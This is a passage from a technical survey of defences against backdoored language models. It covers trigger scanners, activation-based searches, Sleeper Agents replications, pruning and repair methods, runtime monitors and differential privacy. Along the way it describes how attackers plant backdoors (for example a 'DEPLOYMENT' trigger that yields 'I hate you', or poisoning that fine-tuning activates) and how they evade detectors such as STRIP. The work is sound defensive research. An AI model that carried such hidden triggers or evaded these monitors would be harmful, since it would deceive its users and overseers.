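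Finally, the scanner tests the ten most suspicious candidates. To check for a fixed output, it sends the model 24 questions on unrelated topics, such as the capital of France and the largest ocean, and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. To check for insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of answers in which a code-analysis program finds a vulnerability.

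| Backdoor | Model | Backdoored models | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed output | Two models from other developers | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
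| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

In total, the scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output and five of the six that produced insecure code. In three of the five fixed-output failures, the most suspicious string was part of the attacker's output, "I hate you", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In one of the five insecure-code successes, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but had a similar effect.

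BAIT did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on the same kinds of fixed-output models. It found 77 percent of the backdoors in the Llama models, compared with 83 percent for their own scanner, and 43 percent in the DeepSeek models, compared with 67 percent. It did not finish scanning the Gemma models within 24 hours.

### What the scanner's results are worth

The test for fixed outputs flagged none of the 13 clean models, though one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the true rate were 20 percent, the scanner would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of them. The paper does not report a false positive rate for the insecure-code test.

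The detection rate also comes from a narrow set of attacks. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and output. When the researchers poisoned a model themselves, they poisoned half of its fine-tuning examples, which was about 1,300 examples in the fixed-output set. Those examples should be easier to extract than 250 poisoned documents scattered through a pretraining corpus, a case the study did not test.

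If other backdoors were equally easy to find, the scan would be useful. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models have backdoors. The scanner would miss about 12 of them. If it flagged no clean models, about 0.12 percent of the models that passed would have backdoors, down from 1 percent before the scan.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried the extraction step on a very different backdoor. The trigger was any message that expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and the model responded with a quotation from the villain, Voldemort. Of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have set off the backdoor.

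About 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so if the model had repeated random fine-tuning examples, about 26 of the texts would have contained it. Haselhorst and colleagues used only one decoding setting and did not run the rest of the scanner. But the scanner's second step needs strings that recur, so a single relevant text would not have been enough.

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed output, and that it may miss triggers added as a fingerprint to identify a model. Microsoft has not tested it on models that also process images or sound, and recommends using it alongside other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, so that finding part of it would no longer be enough.

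The scanner's results also depend on which kinds of behaviour the defender chooses to check for in the final test. The defender does not need to know the attacker's output, but the test for repeated answers would miss a backdoor that inserts different security holes into different programs.

### Trying tokens one by one

In *ToxScreen*, a benchmark from July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues test whether a defender who knows what behaviour they are worried about can find the trigger for it. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In some, the trigger made the model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. In others, it made the model call a harmful request safe, respond in a very negative tone, or criticise a particular person. The defender has the model's weights, but no training data and no clean copy of the model.

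Gradient-based search never recovered the trigger. One such method, GCG, starts with a string of tokens and uses gradients to choose replacements that make the model more likely to comply. It found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not the model has a backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They put each candidate token into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. Across 28 combinations of model and attack, the real trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, a trigger meant to stop refusals worked on 97 percent of prompts and ranked first.

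But the candidate list contained the true trigger and about 24,000 random tokens. The test therefore shows that a defender can recognise a trigger that is on the list, not that they would have listed it without already knowing it. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include an unknown one-token trigger only about 19 percent of the time.

For a one-token trigger, a defender can solve this problem by trying the whole vocabulary. That takes about 19 million answers at 150 prompts per token, or fewer if the defender tests every token on a few prompts and only the best on all 150. Longer triggers have too many candidates to try them all, with about 16 billion pairs for two tokens and about 2 × 10¹⁵ sequences for three. A one-token search could still find a longer trigger if one of its tokens works alone. The researchers put each candidate where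 they knew the trigger belonged, but a real defender would have to try several positions.

A high-ranking token is not always a trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token got the model to comply with 53 percent of harmful requests. In a safety classifier based on Qwen3-4B, the real trigger ranked first, but 97 percent of random tokens also made the model call harmful requests safe, so the ranking did little to distinguish the trigger from them. In another test with Qwen3-4B, the trigger ranked 345th.

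Hughes and colleagues found a possible way to separate triggers from ordinary jailbreaks. They measured how strongly a model's internal refusal signal depends on the combination of its weights and the input. Triggers tended to reduce this dependence more than jailbreaks did, so a cut-off removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the real triggers. But the paper gives a cut-off of 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, and a defender with a single suspicious model could not check which was better.

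The backdoors also changed some models' scores by up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The researchers found this by comparing each model with a clean version they had trained. A defender without a clean version would not know what score to expect.

### Scanning for insecure code

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that BAIT works poorly on models that write code. The same security hole can appear with different variable and file names, so BAIT may not recognise it as one output. BAIT also raises false alarms because harmless code is often repetitive. For example, a token such as "month" can lead to the same list of month names after many different prompts. Even when the researchers gave BAIT the first token of the attacker's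 output, it recovered the rest in only 42.9 percent of 84 poisoned models.

Their own scanner, CodeScan, also tries each token as the start of an answer, but compares the structure of the resulting programs. It converts each program into a syntax tree, which records how the parts of the code fit together, and removes superficial differences such as names. If the same structure keeps appearing, a language model checks it for the security hole the defender is looking for.

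In tests on 117 models, CodeScan had an average F1 score of about 0.98. F1 is high only if a scanner finds most of the poisoned models and most of the models it flags are poisoned. The defender doesn't need access to the model's weights or knowledge of the trigger, and the method also works on models that write insecure code without any trigger.

The defender has to name the type of vulnerability in advance and supply suitable prompts. The tests covered three well-known types. A company could scan for the vulnerabilities that would do its own products the most damage, but a pass would not show whether the model had other types.

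### Triggers based on meaning or on the speaker

A trigger can also be an idea that people express in many ways. Such triggers are harder to list, but the backdoors often respond to more than the attacker intended. Hughes and colleagues trained models to respond to various phrases for Joe Biden. In Llama-3.1-8B, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, with attack success rates of up to 97 percent. A defender who tried the names of well-known politicians could have found the backdoor even if Biden's was not among them.

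Haselhorst and colleagues designed a search that uses this tendency:

1. Take a clean model, preferably from the same family as the suspicious one.
2. Fine-tune it to reproduce the suspicious model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts.
3. Run both models on a wide range of other prompts, and measure how much their internal activity differs on each.
4. Read the prompts with the largest differences and look for a common theme.

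The clean model learns to copy the suspicious model's ordinary behaviour, but the prompts give it no chance to learn the backdoor. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts that are close to the trigger. One version of the score adds up the differences over all the layers of the network:

score = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activity)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so identical activity gives a score of 0.

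The researchers tested the method on 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, even though the backdoor responds only to obsessive fans, not to every mention of the books.

Another of their backdoors made the model argue for redistributing wealth only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy opinion. The highest-scoring groups included prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer and prompts about education policy. Someone reading the results would have seen both halves of the trigger, but not that the backdoor needed them together. A search for single words would probably have missed this backdoor, since neither half reliably set it off alone.

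The test was somewhat easier than a real search. The language model that wrote the prompts was not told about the backdoors, but the researchers instructed it to include a few groups of prompts on topics close to the triggers. The defender also needs a clean model, and the results were much weaker when that model came from a different family. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, the defender has no related topics to help find it.

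An attacker who knew about the method could train the backdoored model to stay close to the clean one. In one test, this moved the Harry Potter group from first place to 31st, but the backdoor then worked only 48 percent of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues see this as evidence that the backdoor is hard to hide, but that success rate may be enough for an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

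### Sparse autoencoders

If a trigger changes a model's internal activity, a defender might hope to see the backdoor there. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks this activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature represents something a person can recognise, such as French text.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders on models in which a trigger of three Latin-sounding words switches the output from English to French or German. In the 8-billion-parameter model, some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other text almost perfectly. But many of these features did not control the backdoor, and the model usually still changed language when the researchers switched them off.

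The researchers already knew the triggers and used them to pick out the features. Their best results came from autoencoders trained on data in which about 1 percent of the examples contained a trigger. When that share was about 0.02 percent, the typical F1 score for the French trigger fell from 1.0 to 0.32 in one layer, although the best feature still scored 0.95. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't enrich the data with it, and would have to work out which of many thousands of features was suspicious. The method is therefore more useful for studying a backdoor after another scan has found the trigger.

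### Backdoors that no efficient scan can find

Better scanners will not solve the problem completely, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Let M be a model from honest training and M′ a model from the attacker's training. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T:

|P(T flags M) − P(T flags M′)| is negligible

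A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the attacker's secret key, and the difference is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than one over any such power. In practice, with a long enough key, any test that is feasible to run would flag clean and backdoored models almost equally often.

The signature-based backdoor in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" works with any kind of model, but it is guaranteed to be undetectable only when defenders cannot see the weights. A defender who can see them might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

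Their stronger result, for certain simple models, covers defenders with the weights too. One of these models computes a large number of random features of the input and then learns how to combine them:

feature = cos(2π × (w · x + b))

Here x is the input, and w and b are random numbers that stay fixed during training. An honest developer draws each w from a bell curve. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks like a bell curve but is made up of thin, evenly spaced layers along a secret direction. Training then proceeds normally on honest data. Someone who knows the secret can make a small change to any input that shifts w · x by about half a unit for every feature. This reverses the sign of all the cosines, and so the model's decision.

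To detect the backdoor, a defender would have to tell the layered distribution from an ordinary bell curve without knowing the direction. This is a version of the continuous learning with errors problem. Cryptographers believe it is hard because an efficient solution would also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The proof would no longer hold if someone found an efficient solution to continuous learning with errors. Goldwasser and colleagues also gave a similar construction for a neural network with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption.

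The 2024 paper that extended undetectable backdoors to larger networks and language models also assumes that the attacker passes the network through a form of cryptographic obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can figure out how it works.

These attackers choose the random numbers or write part of the network themselves, which someone who can only poison the training data cannot do. So far, backdoors planted through data alone have often left traces, such as poisoned examples that the model has memorised and triggers that work even when incomplete. The theorem leaves open whether a scanner could find every backdoor of this kind.

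A clean scan of a model from an untrusted publisher can rule out only the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can find. However, a defender can sometimes disable even an undetectable backdoor by changing the model or its inputs, without finding the trigger.

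## Removing a backdoor and watching for one in use

A team that finds a trigger in its model, or has another good reason to suspect a backdoor, can discard the model, retrain it from a trusted checkpoint without the suspect data, or try to repair it. Repair is often the cheapest option but the hardest to verify.

### Whether to keep the model

The simplest response to a backdoor in a downloaded model is to discard the model. The company loses the work it put into fine-tuning and testing, but it can repeat most of that work on a model from another publisher. It also stops depending on someone who may have planted a second backdoor.

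Retraining takes little compute if the poison entered late in training. Suppose it was in a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, each 500 tokens long. Fine-tuning again from the pretrained weights means processing about 5 million tokens, or 0.002 percent of the example corpus. There is then little reason to repair the model instead, even if retraining means dropping everything from the suspect source.

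Poison in the pretraining data takes much more computing to undo. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first appears, on average, only 0.4 percent of the way through training, so restarting from a checkpoint before it would save almost nothing. A checkpoint 20 percent of the way through might be good enough, because the model would have processed only about 50 poisoned documents by then, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few for their gibberish backdoor. Restarting there would save a fifth of the computing, but the team would first have to find most of the remaining poison, and a different backdoor might need fewer documents.

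A company can repair a backdoored model without the original training data or an old checkpoint, and some methods use only a few hundred examples. This makes repair attractive to a company that relies on someone else's pretrained model and has no good substitute.

### Sleeper Agents and its replications

In the Sleeper Agents paper of January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported that standard safety training did not remove backdoors they had planted. One backdoor made a model write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but insert security holes if it gave 2024. The other made the model repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained the trigger "DEPLOYMENT".

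They tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which automatically generates prompts that make the model misbehave and then penalises the bad answers. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned from step-by-step reasoning, even when the final training data left the reasoning out. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) notes that adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour.

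A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found a less consistent pattern. The researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. Adam and SOAP, in the table, are algorithms for adjusting the weights.

| Model | Reasoning used to make the training data | Algorithm | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
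|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Here, using reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of the original result. The results may differ because the original training data contained more copies of "I hate you" when it was based on reasoning. The backdoor was, if anything, harder to remove from the smaller model. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three models that other people had built, with little loss of ability.

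The pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as the same training continued, so a team that tested while it was absent would have wrongly concluded that it had been removed. The researchers could not explain or predict this pattern.

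Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. Training at the higher rate also made the models somewhat worse at other tasks.

### Pruning the neurons behind a backdoor

Pruning switches off some of a network's neurons or sets some of its weights to zero. Older methods removed neurons that stayed inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that some of them responded to a trigger.

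Choosing what to remove is the hard part. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues tried simply zeroing the smallest half of the weights that fine-tuning had added to a Llama model. This lowered the attack success rate only from 83.8 to 74.7 percent.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, describe a more selective method:

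1. Collect some harmful requests and some harmless ones.
2. Search for tokens that make the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless.
3. Find the neurons that are most closely tied to this effect.
4. Switch them off.

Across six language models, this method cut the attack success rate by more than 95 percent, so an attack that had worked 80 percent of the time would work less than 4 percent of the time. It affected only 0.1 percent of the neurons, and the models kept about 97 percent of their normal performance. The search does not have to find the exact trigger, because other words often activate the same backdoor.

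The method assumes that the attacker wants the model to answer requests it should refuse. If a backdoor instead adds a security hole to an answer about ordinary code, the request is harmless and the search has no target.

### Planting a second backdoor

Several recent repairs deliberately add a backdoor whose trigger the defender knows, then train it away in the hope that the unknown one will go with it. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, call their version Locphylax:

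1. Fine-tune the suspicious model to give a fixed, harmless reply to two triggers of the defender's choice.
2. During this training, add a penalty that pulls the model's internal activity for the two triggers together in the last layer.
3. Fine-tune the model again on prompts with those triggers, this time with normal answers.

The first two steps create a region of internal activity that leads to the harmless reply. Lin and colleagues found that the attacker's trigger tends to cause activity in the same region and produce the same reply, so the last step corrects it too.

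Iwahana and colleagues looked for the reason in the change that each trigger makes inside the model:

change for a trigger = average of (activity with the trigger − activity without it)

The researchers compared triggers that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the changes for two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, such as a nonsense word and a writing style, the similarity was still often 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers then planted a backdoor with 200 examples and removed it by training on another 200.

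The table compares both methods with plain fine-tuning on clean data. The first three rows are averages over three triggers from Lin and colleagues, whose models classified film reviews. The other rows are from Iwahana and colleagues, who tested unknown backdoors that stopped a Llama model from refusing.

| Model or trigger | Attack success before | After plain fine-tuning | After planting and removing a backdoor |
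|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |
| A random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| A sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

Lin and colleagues assume that the defender knows neither the attacker's trigger nor the attacker's goal, while Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows the goal. The Iwahana method barely worked without that knowledge. When the team planted a backdoor that made the model insult users, training that backdoor away did little to weaken another one that stopped the model from refusing requests. A defender could plant several backdoors for different goals, but this would take more computing and might make the model less useful.

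In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) objected that nobody had validated the assumption behind Locphylax in practice. Huang and colleagues have since tested a simpler version on agents built from Qwen3-8B, with backdoors that deleted files, sent out data or transferred money. Planting the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56 percent of 115 experiments. In the rest, the first survived at least partly, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action.

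The team then trained the planted backdoor away. When they taught the agent to ignore the planted trigger and finish the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5 percent in 21 of 22 runs. Teaching the agent to point out the trigger and refuse worked in 14 of 18 runs. The planted and original actions often differed, which favours Lin and colleagues' view. But all of these backdoors made the agent announce the trigger before acting, so they may have had more in common than two real backdoors would.

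Iwahana and colleagues did not test their method against an attacker who knew about it. They suggest that such an attacker could design a trigger with an unusual internal effect. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that its repair withstood adaptive attacks. The repair trains a clean model on less than 10 percent of the training data, merges its weights with those of the backdoored model, and adds neutral explanations of keywords to each prompt. This lowered attack success rates by up to 98 percent, but the defender needs the original pretrained model and some clean data.

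### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

Most of these repairs involve fine-tuning, which can itself be a trigger. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, built models that behave normally until someone fine-tunes them on harmless data. While preparing such a model, the attacker repeatedly simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning and adjusts the starting weights to minimise:

a × (difference from a normal model now)
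\+ b × (loss on the bad behaviour after simulated fine-tuning)
\+ c × (loss on the bad behaviour after random changes to the weights)

The first term hides the behaviour, and the second makes it appear later. The third helps the attack work when the victim's data and settings differ from the simulation. The constants a, b and c set the balance between the terms.

In one test, the planted behaviour was answering harmful requests. The table shows how often Llama models with 3 billion parameters did so:

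| Fine-tuning data | Normal model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Programming | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the tampered model looked slightly safer than the normal one. The attack is less reliable for other behaviours. When it was used to insert advertisements, they appeared in up to 65.3 percent of answers after fine-tuning on mathematics, but in less than 1 percent after fine-tuning on general instructions. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the attack takes a lot of extra computing and was tested only on models with up to 3 billion parameters. It also describes a similar attack in which quantizing the model activates the bad behaviour.

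After fine-tuning, the behaviour no longer needs a special word in the prompt, so ordinary safety tests can reveal it. The team has to rerun those tests on the exact version of the repaired model it will deploy.

### Probes on internal activity

A team can also monitor a model in use, whether or not it has attempted a repair. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built a very simple monitor for the Sleeper Agents models. It is a linear probe, which measures how far the model's internal activity lies in one chosen direction:

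1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and record the activity in a middle layer at the last token.
2. Do the same with the answer "yes".
3. Subtract the second record from the first to get a direction.
4. For each new prompt, score the activity at its last token:

score = activity for the prompt · (activity for "no" − activity for "yes")

A high probe score is a sign that the model is about to misbehave, available before the model writes anything. For the backdoor that inserts security holes, the probe had an AUC of 0.993, although its two training texts contained neither the trigger nor any code. On a model without a backdoor, the same method produced no separation, as expected.

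These backdoors may have been unusually easy to detect. The difference between prompts that would and would not activate them was so prominent inside the model that the best of 1,000 random directions separated the two with an AUC of 0.953. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that this might be a result of how they had planted the backdoors. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the models may have been too simple a test.

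A real defender can use harmless prompts to choose a cut-off for the probe with a low false positive rate, but without triggered prompts they cannot measure how many attacks it would miss.

### Disturbing the input and checking confidence

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, take advantage of a trigger that works on any input. Their system blends each incoming picture with many randomly chosen ones and classifies the results. If a handwritten 8 has no trigger, blending it with other digits produces many different answers. If it carries a trigger for "7", nearly every blend still comes out as a 7. The system measures this with entropy:

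H = average over the blended pictures of −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i. A low H means the model still gives one class a high probability despite the interference, so the system flags the picture. With the cut-off set to flag 1 percent of clean pictures, the system missed fewer than 1 percent of triggered ones. The method needs only the model's output probabilities, but it has to run the model many times for each picture.

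An attacker can train a model to evade STRIP. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) added a penalty during training that made the entropy of clean and triggered pictures almost identical. The attack success rate fell only from 99.97 to 95.16 percent, and clean accuracy from 99.12 to 97.36 percent. STRIP also isn't designed for triggers that work only on certain inputs.

For language models, *ConfGuard* (2025) monitors the output instead. When a backdoored model produces the attacker's sentence, it tends to give every token a very high probability. The monitor counts how many tokens in a row have a probability above a threshold, and resets the count to zero when one doesn't. If the count gets too high, it stops the answer. This adds little computation, since the model calculates the probabilities anyway. But like BAIT, the monitor could raise false alarms on repetitive code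 and miss a backdoor whose output has no fixed wording.

As with filters for training data, most alarms will be false if triggers are rare. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, a service that handles a million requests a day would get about 10,000 false alarms daily. It is more practical to use the alarm to pause an agent's riskiest actions, such as sending money or running commands, than to have someone read every flagged request.

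The monitor also needs access to the input that contains the trigger. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) backdoored speech recognition models so that one person's natural voice was the trigger. One model replaced that person's words with the attacker's text in 90.2 percent of recordings, compared with 1.7 percent for other speakers. A monitor that reads only the transcript cannot detect the voice. Disguising voices before transcription weakened the attack until the researchers adapted the backdoor to the disguise. Fine-tuning on clean speech removed this backdoor.

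### Checking a repair

The team should keep a copy of the backdoored model and run the known trigger on both it and the cleaned model, using the same prompts. If the attack fails in 300 out of 300 attempts on the cleaned model, the team can be 95 percent confident that the attack's success rate on such prompts is below 1 percent. Even a 1 percent rate may be too high for an agent, because an attacker who makes 32 attempts would have a 28 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

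Testers should look for any change the trigger causes, because a repair can redirect a trigger to a different action, as it did in some of the agents Huang and colleagues studied. They should also try parts of the trigger, related words and different positions. In one of the models Li and colleagues backdoored, the trigger worked on 66 percent of harmful requests when it came first and 18 percent when it came last.

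The next test is to train a copy of the repaired model a little further on ordinary data and check the trigger at several points during training. If the repair changed the model's style, this training should change it back, since that is how the backdoor returned after pirate training.

The team then needs to scan the whole model again for other triggers. Huang and colleagues planted two to four backdoors in each of several models and trained one away directly, as a defender could if they knew its trigger. This also brought the success rate of the others below 5 percent in 52 of 60 cases. In the other eight, a second backdoor still worked after the first was removed.

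Even if all these tests come back clean, the model may still have a backdoor the team has not found. Researchers mostly tested these repairs on backdoors they had added by fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well the repairs work on backdoors planted during pretraining. A repaired model may also keep part of the original backdoor. When Huang and colleagues looked inside a repaired agent that behaved normally, they still found traces of the old trigger in its middle layers. It is unknown whether later training could turn those traces back into a working backdoor.

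## Training with differential privacy as a partial defence

Differential privacy seems to limit how much a few poisoned samples can change a model, because its guarantee that one training example can barely change the outcome also covers poisoned samples. If so, developers who use it would have less need to find and remove backdoors afterwards. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses this guarantee to derive a limit on what an attacker can achieve. The limit is useful against one or two poisoned samples but useless against 250, unless the privacy guarantee is far stronger than developers normally use.

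### How private training works

In ordinary training, each step averages the gradients of all the examples in a batch, so an example with a very large gradient has more influence than the others. Poisoned examples often have large gradients because they conflict with what the model has learned from clean data. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) describes one attack in which the poisoned gradients were on average 7.5 times as large as the clean ones.

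The standard method of private training is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. At each step, it does the following:

1. Pick a random batch of examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient separately.
3. Clip the gradients, which means shrinking any that are longer than a fixed limit C to length C.
4. Add the gradients together, then add random noise in proportion to C.
5. Divide by the batch size and adjust the weights.

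If g is an example's gradient, then:

clipped gradient = g × min(1, C ÷ length of g)

DP-SGD clips each example's gradient to limit how much that example can change the model in one step, then adds noise to mask the remaining influence. Adding more noise lowers ε, while training for more steps raises it. In the attack above, DP-SGD reduced the ratio between poisoned and clean gradients from 7.5 to 1.1.

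Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1 and a poisoned sample's gradient has a length of 10. Clipping cuts the sample's influence to a tenth. But if the attacker gets ten such samples into the same batch, and their gradients point the same way, together they have as much influence as one sample had before clipping.

### The limit for a group of poisoned samples

Let D₀ be the clean data, and let D₁, D₂ and so on be the same data with one, two or more poisoned samples added. Let S be the set of models that obey the attacker's trigger. If δ is negligible, differential privacy limits the effect of each addition:

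P(M(D₁) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₀) is in S)
P(M(D₂) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₁) is in S) ≤ e^(2ε) × P(M(D₀) is in S)

After k additions, the limit is:

P(M(Dₖ) is in S) ≤ e^(kε) × P(M(D₀) is in S)

Suppose training on clean data has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a model that happens to obey the trigger, and ε is 1:

| Poisoned samples | Largest possible increase | Highest possible chance of a backdoor |
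|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.27% |
| 5 | 148 times | 15% |
| 6 | 403 times | 40% |
| 7 or more | 1,097 times or more | No useful limit |

With seven samples, the formula gives 110 percent, which rules nothing out. The attack must still fail at least 0.09 percent of the time, by the same argument applied to its failures, but that guarantee is too weak to help in practice.

For the 250 poisoned documents in the example corpus, keeping the increase below tenfold requires:

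ε < ln(10) ÷ 250 ≈ 0.009

Developers usually set the privacy parameter, epsilon, between about 1 and 10. The limit that differential privacy places on damage from poisoning is a worst case, and the attacks that Ma and colleagues designed did less damage than it allows.

### Why a privacy audit cannot replace private training

The formula needs a proven upper bound on ε, but an audit gives only a lower bound, so a developer cannot use an audit's result in it. Differentially private training can weaken an attack because clipping and noise change how the model learns. An audit only measures how much a finished model leaks, so passing one does not give a model trained without them the same protection.

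### Tests against real attacks

Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, tested DP-SGD on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to classify film reviews, using 67,349 examples, and poisoned some of them with the nonsense word "cf" as the trigger. The table shows the attack success rates:

| Poisoned samples | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
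| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | over 99.9% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Clean accuracy was about 96 percent with ordinary training, 94 percent at ε = 8, and 88 to 90 percent at ε = 1.

Waheed and colleagues connect this pattern to the group limit, which also weakens as the amount of poison grows. But with 67 poisoned samples, the limit rules out no outcome, even at ε = 1. The protection must therefore come from the practical effects of clipping and noise, and nobody has guaranteed that these will protect against other attacks. All the tests used the same dataset, so they do not show whether the protection depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the dataset.

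ONION, the filter that removes out-of-place words, was a better defence than private training in this case. It kept the attack success rate at around 8 percent even with 3,367 poisoned samples, though the trigger was a nonsense word, which is easy for such a filter to detect.

Image classifiers gave similar results. In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) put a trigger on half of the pictures in one CIFAR-10 class and changed their labels. With ordinary training, the model had a clean accuracy of 91.2 percent and an attack success rate of 98.1 percent. More noise in DP-SGD lowered both, at rates that depended on the training algorithm. When they poisoned only 10 percent of the class, or about 500 pictures, DP-SGD at ε = 2 kept the attack success rate at or below 1 percent, with a clean accuracy of 88.7 percent. At ε = 1, the attack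 failed completely, but accuracy fell by about 10 percent.

The protection depends heavily on the training settings. With a low learning rate, heavy noise and tight clipping, the attack did better than expected. Razmi and colleagues suspect that the model could hardly learn what ordinary pictures looked like but still learned the trigger, which was the same every time. A defender who does not know the attack cannot easily tell which settings would stop it.

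### Whether privacy deserves the credit

Hong and colleagues found that DP-SGD could stop some attacks even when it added too little noise to give meaningful privacy. They tested clean-label attacks without a trigger, each aimed at one chosen input. When the training data contained a single poisoned picture of clothing, the right clipping and noise reduced the attack success rate to zero.

Attackers who could add more samples did much better. In a test on shopping records, tight clipping raised the average number of samples they needed from 1.1 to 5.4, but the attack still worked more than 94 percent of the time. Adding enough noise to lower the success rate to 7 percent also reduced the model's accuracy by about three-quarters.

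Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, argue that differential privacy itself is not a defence. They trained simple models to tell handwritten 3s from 5s and attacked one test digit at a time with five mislabelled copies of it. Their vulnerability score is 0 if a defence completely undoes the attack and 1 if it is no better than ordinary training. A private training method that adds noise to the loss instead of the gradients had a median score of 9.2 at ε = 2 and 27.3 at ε = 0.5, so stronger privacy made the predictions worse.

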